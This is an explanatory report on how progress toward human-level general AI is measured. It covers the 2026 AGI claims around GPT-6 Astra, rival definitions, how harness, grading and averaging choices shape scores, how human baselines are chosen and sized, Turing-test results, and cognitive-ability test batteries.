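# How progress toward human-level general AI is measured, and what test scores can show

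## What "human-level general AI" means and how a test score is made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and about whether any existing system meets it. To judge how close AI has come, they test systems on exam questions, puzzles, programming jobs and office tasks on a simulated computer. They then compare each system's results with the results of rival systems, earlier systems and people. Because researchers don't agree on what counts as AGI, a claim that it has arrived always rests on an argument as well as a score.

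### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most intelligent model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He did not say which definition he meant. He conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), and when reporters pressed him he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). Goldstuck also notes that OpenAI's launch page did not declare Astra to be AGI.

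Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted on X that AGI had arrived. Huang had made a similar announcement in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where his criterion was an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. This was a modest criterion. R&D World reports that the company could be an app that was briefly popular and then died away, and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post omitted the criterion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the September claim.

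The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own AGI conference and journal, published a reply on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore collected the tests that researchers have proposed and looked for evidence of how Astra does on each.

Proposed tests include Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI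 researcher, proposed ten very different tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. They would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

The society found results for Astra in reasoning, computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but no direct results for much of the rest of the collection. Nobody had given Astra the imitation game or the Lovelace Test, so the society used evidence from earlier GPT models. In an experiment with one of those models, GPT-4.5, people held five-minute conversations and then had to guess which of two partners was human, as IEEE Spectrum recounts in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. Elsewhere the society relied on estimates, and for some abilities it identified no comparable test, according to Diario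 TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. It concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim.

That is a weaker verdict than "Astra is not AGI", because an untested ability may be present or absent. A claim about one system also needs results from that system, and the society was careful not to credit Astra with another model's work. In the same weeks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A different, more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it.

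Some evidence on household chores came in November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.1 points out of 100 across the ten tasks. These results weigh heavily against Astra for anyone who takes the coffee test seriously, but someone who defines AGI by cognitive work alone can set them aside.

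### Definitions and the measurements they need

People now use both old and new definitions of AGI. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The current debate relies mostly on three definitions, and each would lead to a quite different test.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Because this standard covers a person's whole range of abilities, the natural way to measure it is with a battery, a set of tests that cover different abilities and are reported together. The paper bases its ten domains, which include reasoning, memory and perception, on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing.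 On this definition, a gap in one domain matters even if the system excels in the others. The models the paper examined largely lacked long-term memory storage, which any educated adult has.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. Testing this definition would require a list of the work people pay for, a way to weight it, a comparison with people who do that work for a living, and a rule about how much help the system may have. Memory and perception would count only to the extent that the work depends on them.

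Fortune's launch-day report (2026) says OpenAI's definition covers *all* economically valuable work, but a system could easily meet a standard of "most" and still fall short of that. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of distinct tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the Astra launch left out one of OpenAI's own economic-work benchmarks, which is a little awkward given the charter.

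An economist might measure progress with economic data instead of tests. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that he would watch real interest rates, because they should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Rates near 10% would fit the growth that some AI executives talk about, but Halperin sees nothing close to that. However, real interest rates reflect what investors expect AI to do to growth, and a system could meet the charter's definition before investors noticed or firms put it to use.

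François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He reasoned that a developer can make a system skilled at any particular task with enough training data, so skill alone reveals little about the learner. A tester who adopts this definition needs tasks that the system has never practised, and must count what it uses to learn them, such as examples or moves. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the companies did, similarly argues in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

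The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system trained on nearly every paid task, but very slow to learn new ones, could satisfy the charter and fall far short of Chollet's standard. A fast learner that knew almost nothing would fail the charter but might do well by Chollet's standard. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in Chollet's series, measures one specific part of AGI, and that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

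Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has defined human-level general AI more broadly, as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted by Science Friday. If a system fails ordinary tasks, that is evidence against a claim that it meets this definition, but confirming the claim is much harder because every finite test leaves tasks out.

According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, four scholars there argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, starting from Turing's question. Marcus and two colleagues responded in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high benchmark performance, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

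### Levels instead of a finishing line

Part of the confusion comes from treating "general" and "very capable" as one property. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them for almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived with them for that reason.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a grid that separates breadth from depth of performance. On breadth, a system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly bounded task, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Depth of performance ranges from level 0 ("No AI") to level 5.

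| Level | Performance | Narrow systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo |
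| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-structure program AlphaFold |

In the general column, the paper placed chatbots such as ChatGPT in the first row and left the higher rows empty. The grid replaces "Is it AGI?" with the question of where a system belongs on it, which is easier to discuss. It also specifies the human comparison more exactly than most definitions do, by using *skilled* adults, meaning people who have the skill in question. A translation system, for example, is compared with people who can translate. The paper doesn't specify which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system has to master, so two testers could accept the grid and still place Astra in different rows.

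The labels are also no longer always tied to percentiles. Forrester, a research firm, classes Astra as an early form of "competent" AGI using three criteria of its own: learning, collaboration and tool-building. Its analysts concede that the learning they observed lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable, Diario TI reports.

### How a score comes about

In September Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It managed, he told Roytburg, "But I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." Suppose a tester wants to turn this anecdote about one chore into a score.

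She starts by choosing tasks. Besides the playlists, she picks three more chores: filling in a change-of-address form, sorting a folder of photographs by date, and cancelling a subscription and claiming the refund. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Researchers often call it a task suite when, as here, the tasks are longer and the system uses tools to carry them out. Her four chores now stand in for everything people do on a home computer, and someone else would have picked different ones.

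Next she needs a harness, the software around the model during the test. A language model can't click on anything by itself, so the harness sends it the task and an image of the screen, carries out the clicks the model chooses, keeps a record of earlier steps and stops the run after, say, an hour. The harness can greatly affect the results. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which the company Robocurve had Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, taking a median of 16.6 minutes, and in all 10 with better controls, taking a median of 4 minutes.

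Elicitation is researchers' term for the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. A low score may reflect a poor set-up if there was too little elicitation, and a score obtained with a great deal of it may reflect conditions that ordinary users never meet. According to Diario TI, OpenAI warned in its launch material that it tested Astra in research environments or through its programming interface, and that the model may behave differently in ChatGPT.

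A model's output varies from one run to the next, so our tester runs each chore five times, for twenty runs in all. She also has to decide whether anyone may help the model. If help isn't allowed, Halperin's playlist transfer counts as a failure.

Next, she grades the runs. For the playlist chore, a program compares the finished playlists with the originals. Where no program can check the work, human experts or another AI model have to judge it. She can grade each run pass or fail, or give partial credit. In this invented case, three of the playlist runs fail, but each moved 90% of the songs. The failed runs at the other chores achieved nothing.

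| Chore | Runs passed | Pass rate | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move playlists | 2 of 5 | 40% | 94% |
| Change-of-address form | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sort photographs | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Cancel and claim refund | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Whole suite | 12 of 20 | 60% | 73.5% |

The last step is averaging, and 60% and 73.5% are both accurate summaries of the same twenty runs. The model would score 100% if a chore counted as solved when any of its five runs succeeded, and 25% if all five had to succeed. If the tester had left out the refund, the plain pass rate would have been 73%. Scores in real reports vary in the same way. In the humanoid benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts but had a mean score of 71.0, because unfinished assignments earned points.

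So a percentage means little unless readers know the choices behind it, and it can change after publication. Fortune found that OpenAI withdrew its Astra launch post soon after publishing it, then reposted it with different figures that seemed to favour Astra. Some of the figures later changed again. OpenAI said it withdrew the post for a reason unrelated to the benchmark figures.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks the models are given. If the tester has thirty adults do the same four chores and they pass 90% of the time, her human baseline is 90%. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, as would happen if next year's models scored 97%, 98% and 99% on her suite. The remaining failures might then be due as much to a badly worded chore as to the models. Brockman announced on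 launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called for benchmarks to advance along with the models. It has also said that saturating this one would not prove AGI.

### Better, faster, closer

People use a single score to judge which system is better, how fast systems are improving, and how close they are to human ability. Each judgment requires different evidence.

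Ranking two systems is the least demanding use of test scores. It requires the same tasks and comparable harnesses, but no human test-takers. The ranking holds only for those tasks. For example, whether Astra was an advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, depended on what the buyer wanted done. At launch, Goldstuck reports, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

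The speed of progress is harder to measure. From Sol to Astra, scores rose 23.3 percentage points on AutomationBench but only 5.7 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in real software. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, the score rose 6.9 points, but it doesn't reflect the drop in time per task from 75 minutes to 40. These gains can't sensibly be averaged into a rate of progress, because a point on one test is not the same amount of ability as a point on another. Even within one test, the last ten points may be far harder to gain than the first ten. Estimating speed requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal gains in ability, and tests on which scores can still rise.

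Measuring how close a model is to human level requires a human baseline and reason to think the tasks represent the range of abilities in the definition being used. Professionals might not score 100% on Agents' Last Exam, so Astra's 59.3% does not mean it is 59.3% of the way to professional level. The comparison also depends on which people are tested. In the chores example, a model that passes 60% of the time is well below human level if the baseline is thirty adults who pass 90% of the time. If the tester had recruited people who had never used Spotify or claimed a refund online, and they had passed half the time, the same twenty runs would have put the model above human level.

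## Choosing the humans that AI systems are compared with

In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. That was above or below human level depending on which humans were chosen for comparison. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%, while the exam's creators estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. Each question has four options, so a person who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest would do about as well as the Turk workers.

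The two human figures were also produced differently. The Turk workers answered the questions, while the expert figure is an estimate. Many of the questions came from practice papers for real exams, so Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, looked up what a test-taker at the 95th percentile scores on those exams (around 87% on the US medical licensing exam, for instance). Where they had no such record, they made "an educated guess". By late 2024 the best models were scoring around 90% on MMLU, level with the expert estimate. Because that estimate is partly guesswork, a lead or deficit of a point or two against it means very little.

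### Specialists, outsiders and composite experts

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the scores of people who took GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent over half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web. A model that scored 50% would therefore be well above the skilled outsiders but well below the specialists. A model that scored 70% would beat the specialists only if their errors were not discounted.

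The specialist score is also a composite, because biologists answered the biology questions and physicists the physics. If the three sciences had equal shares of the test, a physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in the other two would score about 44% overall. MMLU's expert score combines even more fields, and nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and several dozen other subjects at once. A composite is a reasonable standard for a system that might replace a panel of advisers, but it's much higher than "a human expert" suggests.

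Most current reports use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection guarantees the original specialists a perfect score and the outsiders a low one, so neither score is a usable baseline. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) nevertheless gives the specialists' 65% and the outsiders' 34% as scores on Diamond, although they are scores on the full set.

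A better figure for specialists on GPQA Diamond is about 70%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the research group Epoch AI and puts the leading models at 85–88%. The preprint dates from April 2026, so this autumn's models probably score higher. The models outscore both outsiders and PhD-level specialists on GPQA, so the choice between those two groups no longer affects whether the models score higher than the humans. The best specialist in each subfield might still outscore them.

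### The 90% figure for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand academics and other specialists. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains, and that the best model in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 48.4%. The article gives no source for the human figure. *ReThinker* (2026) also gives an expert average above 90%, but the passage doesn't describe any test of people.

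In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected the questions, reviewed them and ran the models, but their results contain no human score. The abstract nevertheless describes a significant gap between the models and the "expert human frontier". Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, which is some reason to think specialists could answer many of them, but it doesn't show what percentage they would get right.

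Phan and colleagues' measurements suggest a figure below 90%. They had experts from leading US research universities audit samples of 200 questions, let the question-writers reply to objections, and estimated that experts disagree with the official answer 15.4% of the time. The rate was about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. A specialist who disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions and matched it on the rest would score about 85%. This argument is rough, since auditing an answer is different from sitting an exam and the disagreement rate surely varies by subject, but it is better evidence than the 90% figure, which is not based on a test.

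The selection of questions can also bias comparisons between models and people. Before an exact-answer question could be submitted to Humanity's Last Exam, it had to defeat every model in a panel that included GPT-4o and o1. A multiple-choice question had to defeat all but one. No similar filter removed questions that specialists could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low model scores at launch resulted partly from this design.

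| Test | People | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | Measured |
| MMLU | Experts | 89.8% | Estimate from exam percentiles and guesses |
| GPQA, full set | Skilled outsiders with web access | 34% | Measured |
| GPQA, full set | Specialists | 65% (74% after discount) | Measured |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists | About 70% | Epoch AI's figure, cited by Romero and colleagues |
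| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists | "Around 90%" | No measurement cited |

### Time, tools, pay and instructions

Test conditions, as well as the choice of whom to recruit, can affect the human score that AI systems are compared with. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes those conditions in unusual detail. On one test of practical virology, novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1% and experts 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the figures were 10.4% and 31.0%, and AI models working alone averaged 41.1%. All these scores look low because test-takers had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten.

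The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Banning colleagues makes sense if the aim is to measure one person's knowledge, but a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague. More time might also have helped the experts, although the novices' scores without AI stayed largely flat as they worked.

Most of the people who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little financial reason to work hard on difficult questions, and if a group doesn't try very hard, its scores are too easy for a model to beat.

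*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools, and for recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Identical instructions are hard to achieve. In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave the human participants the key scientific paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. The first difference helped the people and the second presumably hurt them, and there is no good way to work out the net effect.

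It has also become difficult to find people working without AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries in search results, but they concede that someone may have used a chatbot elsewhere. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) raises the same worry about its human baseline, the fastest recorded solutions to mathematical programming puzzles published on the Project Euler website between May 2025 and April 2026. Some of those solvers may have had AI help. If they did, the comparison understates how well models perform relative to unaided people.

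Such problems are common. Kevin Wei, a co-author of Romero and colleagues' paper, led a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluation. Romero and colleagues summarise its main findings as samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already found enough faults in language benchmarks to reject the claims of superhuman performance made at the time, but added that the same faults made it impossible to conclude that people were still ahead.

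Better reporting would at least let readers see these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. The "around 90%" for Humanity's Last Exam would not meet the first of these requirements, stating the number of participants.

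Testers seldom remeasure a human baseline. *CogArena* (2026), a set of interactive psychology experiments for AI agents, comes fairly close to doing so. Its early versions used the authors' own estimates of human performance. The current release replaces those estimates with values recomputed from the archives of the original experiments, wherever data exist. But the people in those archives took the original experiments, which differ from CogArena's versions. CogArena's visual recognition items, for example, are probably easier than the photographs in the source study, so people would likely beat the official human score on them. An agent that matches that score may therefore still be below human level.

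### How many people

Suppose a tester gives a test to ten people drawn at random from the population and sets the human bar at the second-best score. On average, the ten scores divide the population into eleven equal parts, nine of which are below the second-best score. The bar is therefore on average at 9/11, or about the 82nd percentile.

Any single group of ten can land a long way from that average. The bar falls below a given percentile *x* (written as a fraction) when at least nine of the ten people do, and the probability of that is

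10*x*⁹(1 − *x*) + *x*¹⁰.

In 90% of such studies, the "human bar" would fall between about the 61st and 96th percentiles of the population, with 5% of studies below that range and 5% above it. At the bottom of the range, 39% of the population would beat the bar, and at the top only 4% would. A model exactly as good as a person at the 75th percentile would clear the bar in about 24% of such studies, even though the model and the test are the same in all of them.

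A larger sample makes the bar more precise. With a hundred people and the bar at the eighteenth-best score, the average is still about the 82nd percentile, but the 90% range shrinks to roughly the 76th to the 88th. The number of attempts is a poor substitute for the number of people. *Think Fast* (2026) reports 733 attempts at problems from 12 families of benchmarks, but they come from 31 participation records, and the paper gives no count of distinct people because its two sources of data had no shared identifiers. One very quick participant could account for a good share of the attempts.

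The calculation also assumes random selection, but *Think Fast* recruited participants through its authors' professional networks. No formula for sampling error corrects for that. If people in those networks are better at logic problems than the public, testing a thousand of them would give a precise estimate that is too high for the public.

When AI systems are compared with the best human performers, the result also depends on how many people took part. The best of ten randomly chosen people is on average at the 91st percentile, and the best of a thousand is at the 99.9th. The Project Euler study averages the times of the fastest few solvers of each puzzle and checks how its results change with the number of solvers included. A puzzle that more people tried on its first day will tend to have faster top solvers, whether or not it was easier.

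### One scale for all of humanity

Romero and colleagues would stop comparing models with whichever group happened to take the test, and relate each question to the whole world's population instead. If a fraction *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *B* sets the size of a step. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Suppose 60% of graduates can answer some question but only 6% of humanity can. Judged by the graduates it has a level of 0.2, and judged by everyone it has a level of 1.2, so a model that can just manage it looks ordinary in the first case and rather impressive in the second.

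Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from public results such as PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' schoolwork. They describe the test-takers to a language model and ask it to estimate how the world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and forgetting. An AI system therefore helps set the human baseline for other AI systems. To check the method, they had the model predict full-sample results from subgroup results, where they knew the true answer, and the best versions made small errors. This is some evidence that the method works between groups in the data, but it doesn't test the much larger extrapolation to the billions of people whom no such survey covers. On the resulting scales, current models rank higher against humanity in knowledge than in the other abilities.

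### People as judges

In the Turing test, one person competes with the machine and another, the interrogator, decides who won. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the experiment with GPT-4.5 that the AGI Society later drew on. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. The interrogator messaged the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

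Two of the language models played with and without a "persona" prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators who were just guessing would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half its games. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human.

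| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed in both groups, and interrogators chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, it was chosen by Prolific workers 42% of the time, which counts as a pass because it was not significantly below chance, but it clearly failed among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots and current slang, to recognise each other.

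A pass that rests on finding no significant difference is weak when there are few games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, where judges were right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the number of games, is 0.03, close to the zero expected from guessing. But with only 36 games, the 95% range is about −0.30 to 0.36, so the result is also consistent with judges being right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time. GPT-4.5's score in San Diego doesn't have this weakness, because it was well above 50% in two separate groups.

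The San Diego trial is good evidence that a suitably prompted model could stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation. Critics have long objected that this kind of test measures imitation. Jones and Bergen largely agree, and call it a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something. The persona prompt accordingly told the model that it didn't have broad knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend to.

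Jones and Bergen argue that the models didn't win through stylistic tricks alone. To win in this format, a machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game, and they say slang and missing full stops aren't enough for that. This is a fair reply to the claim that the interrogators were merely careless. But the real person was a student or an online worker chatting for about four minutes, and the prompt that helped GPT-4.5 beat them would lower its score on GPQA.

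## Test batteries based on human cognitive abilities

Measuring the breadth of an AI system's abilities requires deciding which abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from a century of intelligence testing, while Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience. Both list ten abilities, but the lists lead to different tests and different ways of reporting the results.

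### Where the list of abilities comes from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, describes how mental abilities vary from person to person. Its evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains results on many tests in terms of a smaller number of underlying abilities.

Suppose a psychologist gives several thousand people four tests: vocabulary, general facts, mental rotation of shapes, and paper folding. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. Vocabulary and general facts correlate at 0.72, mental rotation and paper folding at 0.56, and every other pair at roughly 0.3. Two underlying abilities would explain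 this pattern. She might call them "knowledge" and "visual processing", but those labels are her interpretation of what the tests have in common.

In the model, each person's score on a test is the underlying ability multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.9 for general facts reproduce the correlation between those two tests, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Loadings of 0.8 for mental rotation and 0.7 for folding do the same for that pair. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5, vocabulary and mental rotation should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, as they roughly do. Because the abilities are correlated, psychologists can also look for a general factor behind them, which they call *g*.

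Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results of many such studies in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning at the bottom. By the 2000s, almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly. *A Definition of AGI* calls it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but also cites published challenges to it.

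Factor analysis works only on differences between people. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not correlate with anything, so it would never appear as a factor. A list of abilities built this way could therefore miss something that every person has and a machine lacks.

### Ten domains at ten points each

Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier led the work on MMLU, wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 co-authors, including Marcus and Kevin McGrew, who has published extensively on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They turned the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". Their results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) were as follows:

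| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Pass US school-leaving exams with the top grade | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Proofread a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level geometry problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a sequence of patterns | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2% | 4% |
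| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from an earlier session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

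The battery is a specification rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes the battery harder for developers to train for, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

Many of the points depend on thresholds. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucination (stating invented facts as true) only if its error rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with no internet access. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary co-written by one of the paper's authors, reports that GPT-5's rate was over 30%. If a successor cut the rate to 6%, users would notice a great improvement, but the model would still earn none of the four points.

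For induction, the battery uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. Hendrycks and his co-authors had two private sets of these puzzles, each in a picture version and a version described in words. On each version, a model earns nothing for a score below the human median, one point from the 50th to the 90th percentile, and two points from the 90th upwards, so nine people in ten would get less than full marks. The mathematics domain also includes multivariate calculus. Most well-educated adults would therefore score less than 100%, although the paper sets its standard at a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone "highly proficient" across all the domains. The paper gives totals for two models but none for a person, so it is hard to tell how far 57% is below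 an ordinary graduate's score.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not take in images or sound. Ten of the 30 points came from visual and auditory processing, and two more from working-memory tasks that involve images or combine them with other inputs. Reasoning and mathematics together contributed thirteen points, mostly for tasks that GPT-4 could attempt but failed.

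### The zero for memory

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. The tests measure ordinary recall. A model reads a 3,000-word story, learns a cipher, or is told that its user wants a particular sign-off on emails. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester asks about the plot, refers to the cipher by name, or requests an email without mentioning the preference.

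To test a model's long-term memory, testers must question it in a new session and disable external tools such as internet search. In the same session, the model could look back at the earlier text in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *A Definition of AGI* calls this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" because the model uses strong working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. The workaround is expensive and fails once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

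A model that stops learning after training and keeps no record between sessions is bound to fail all of these tests. Both models scored zero because of how they were built, and a slightly better or worse model of that kind would have scored the same. In February 2026 Hassabis still described models as "kind of frozen" after release, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

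Khoja and Hiscott argue that memory storage is the only domain that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can probably fix the rest. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A score above 95% requires more than half the points in every domain, including memory storage, because no domain is worth more than ten points.

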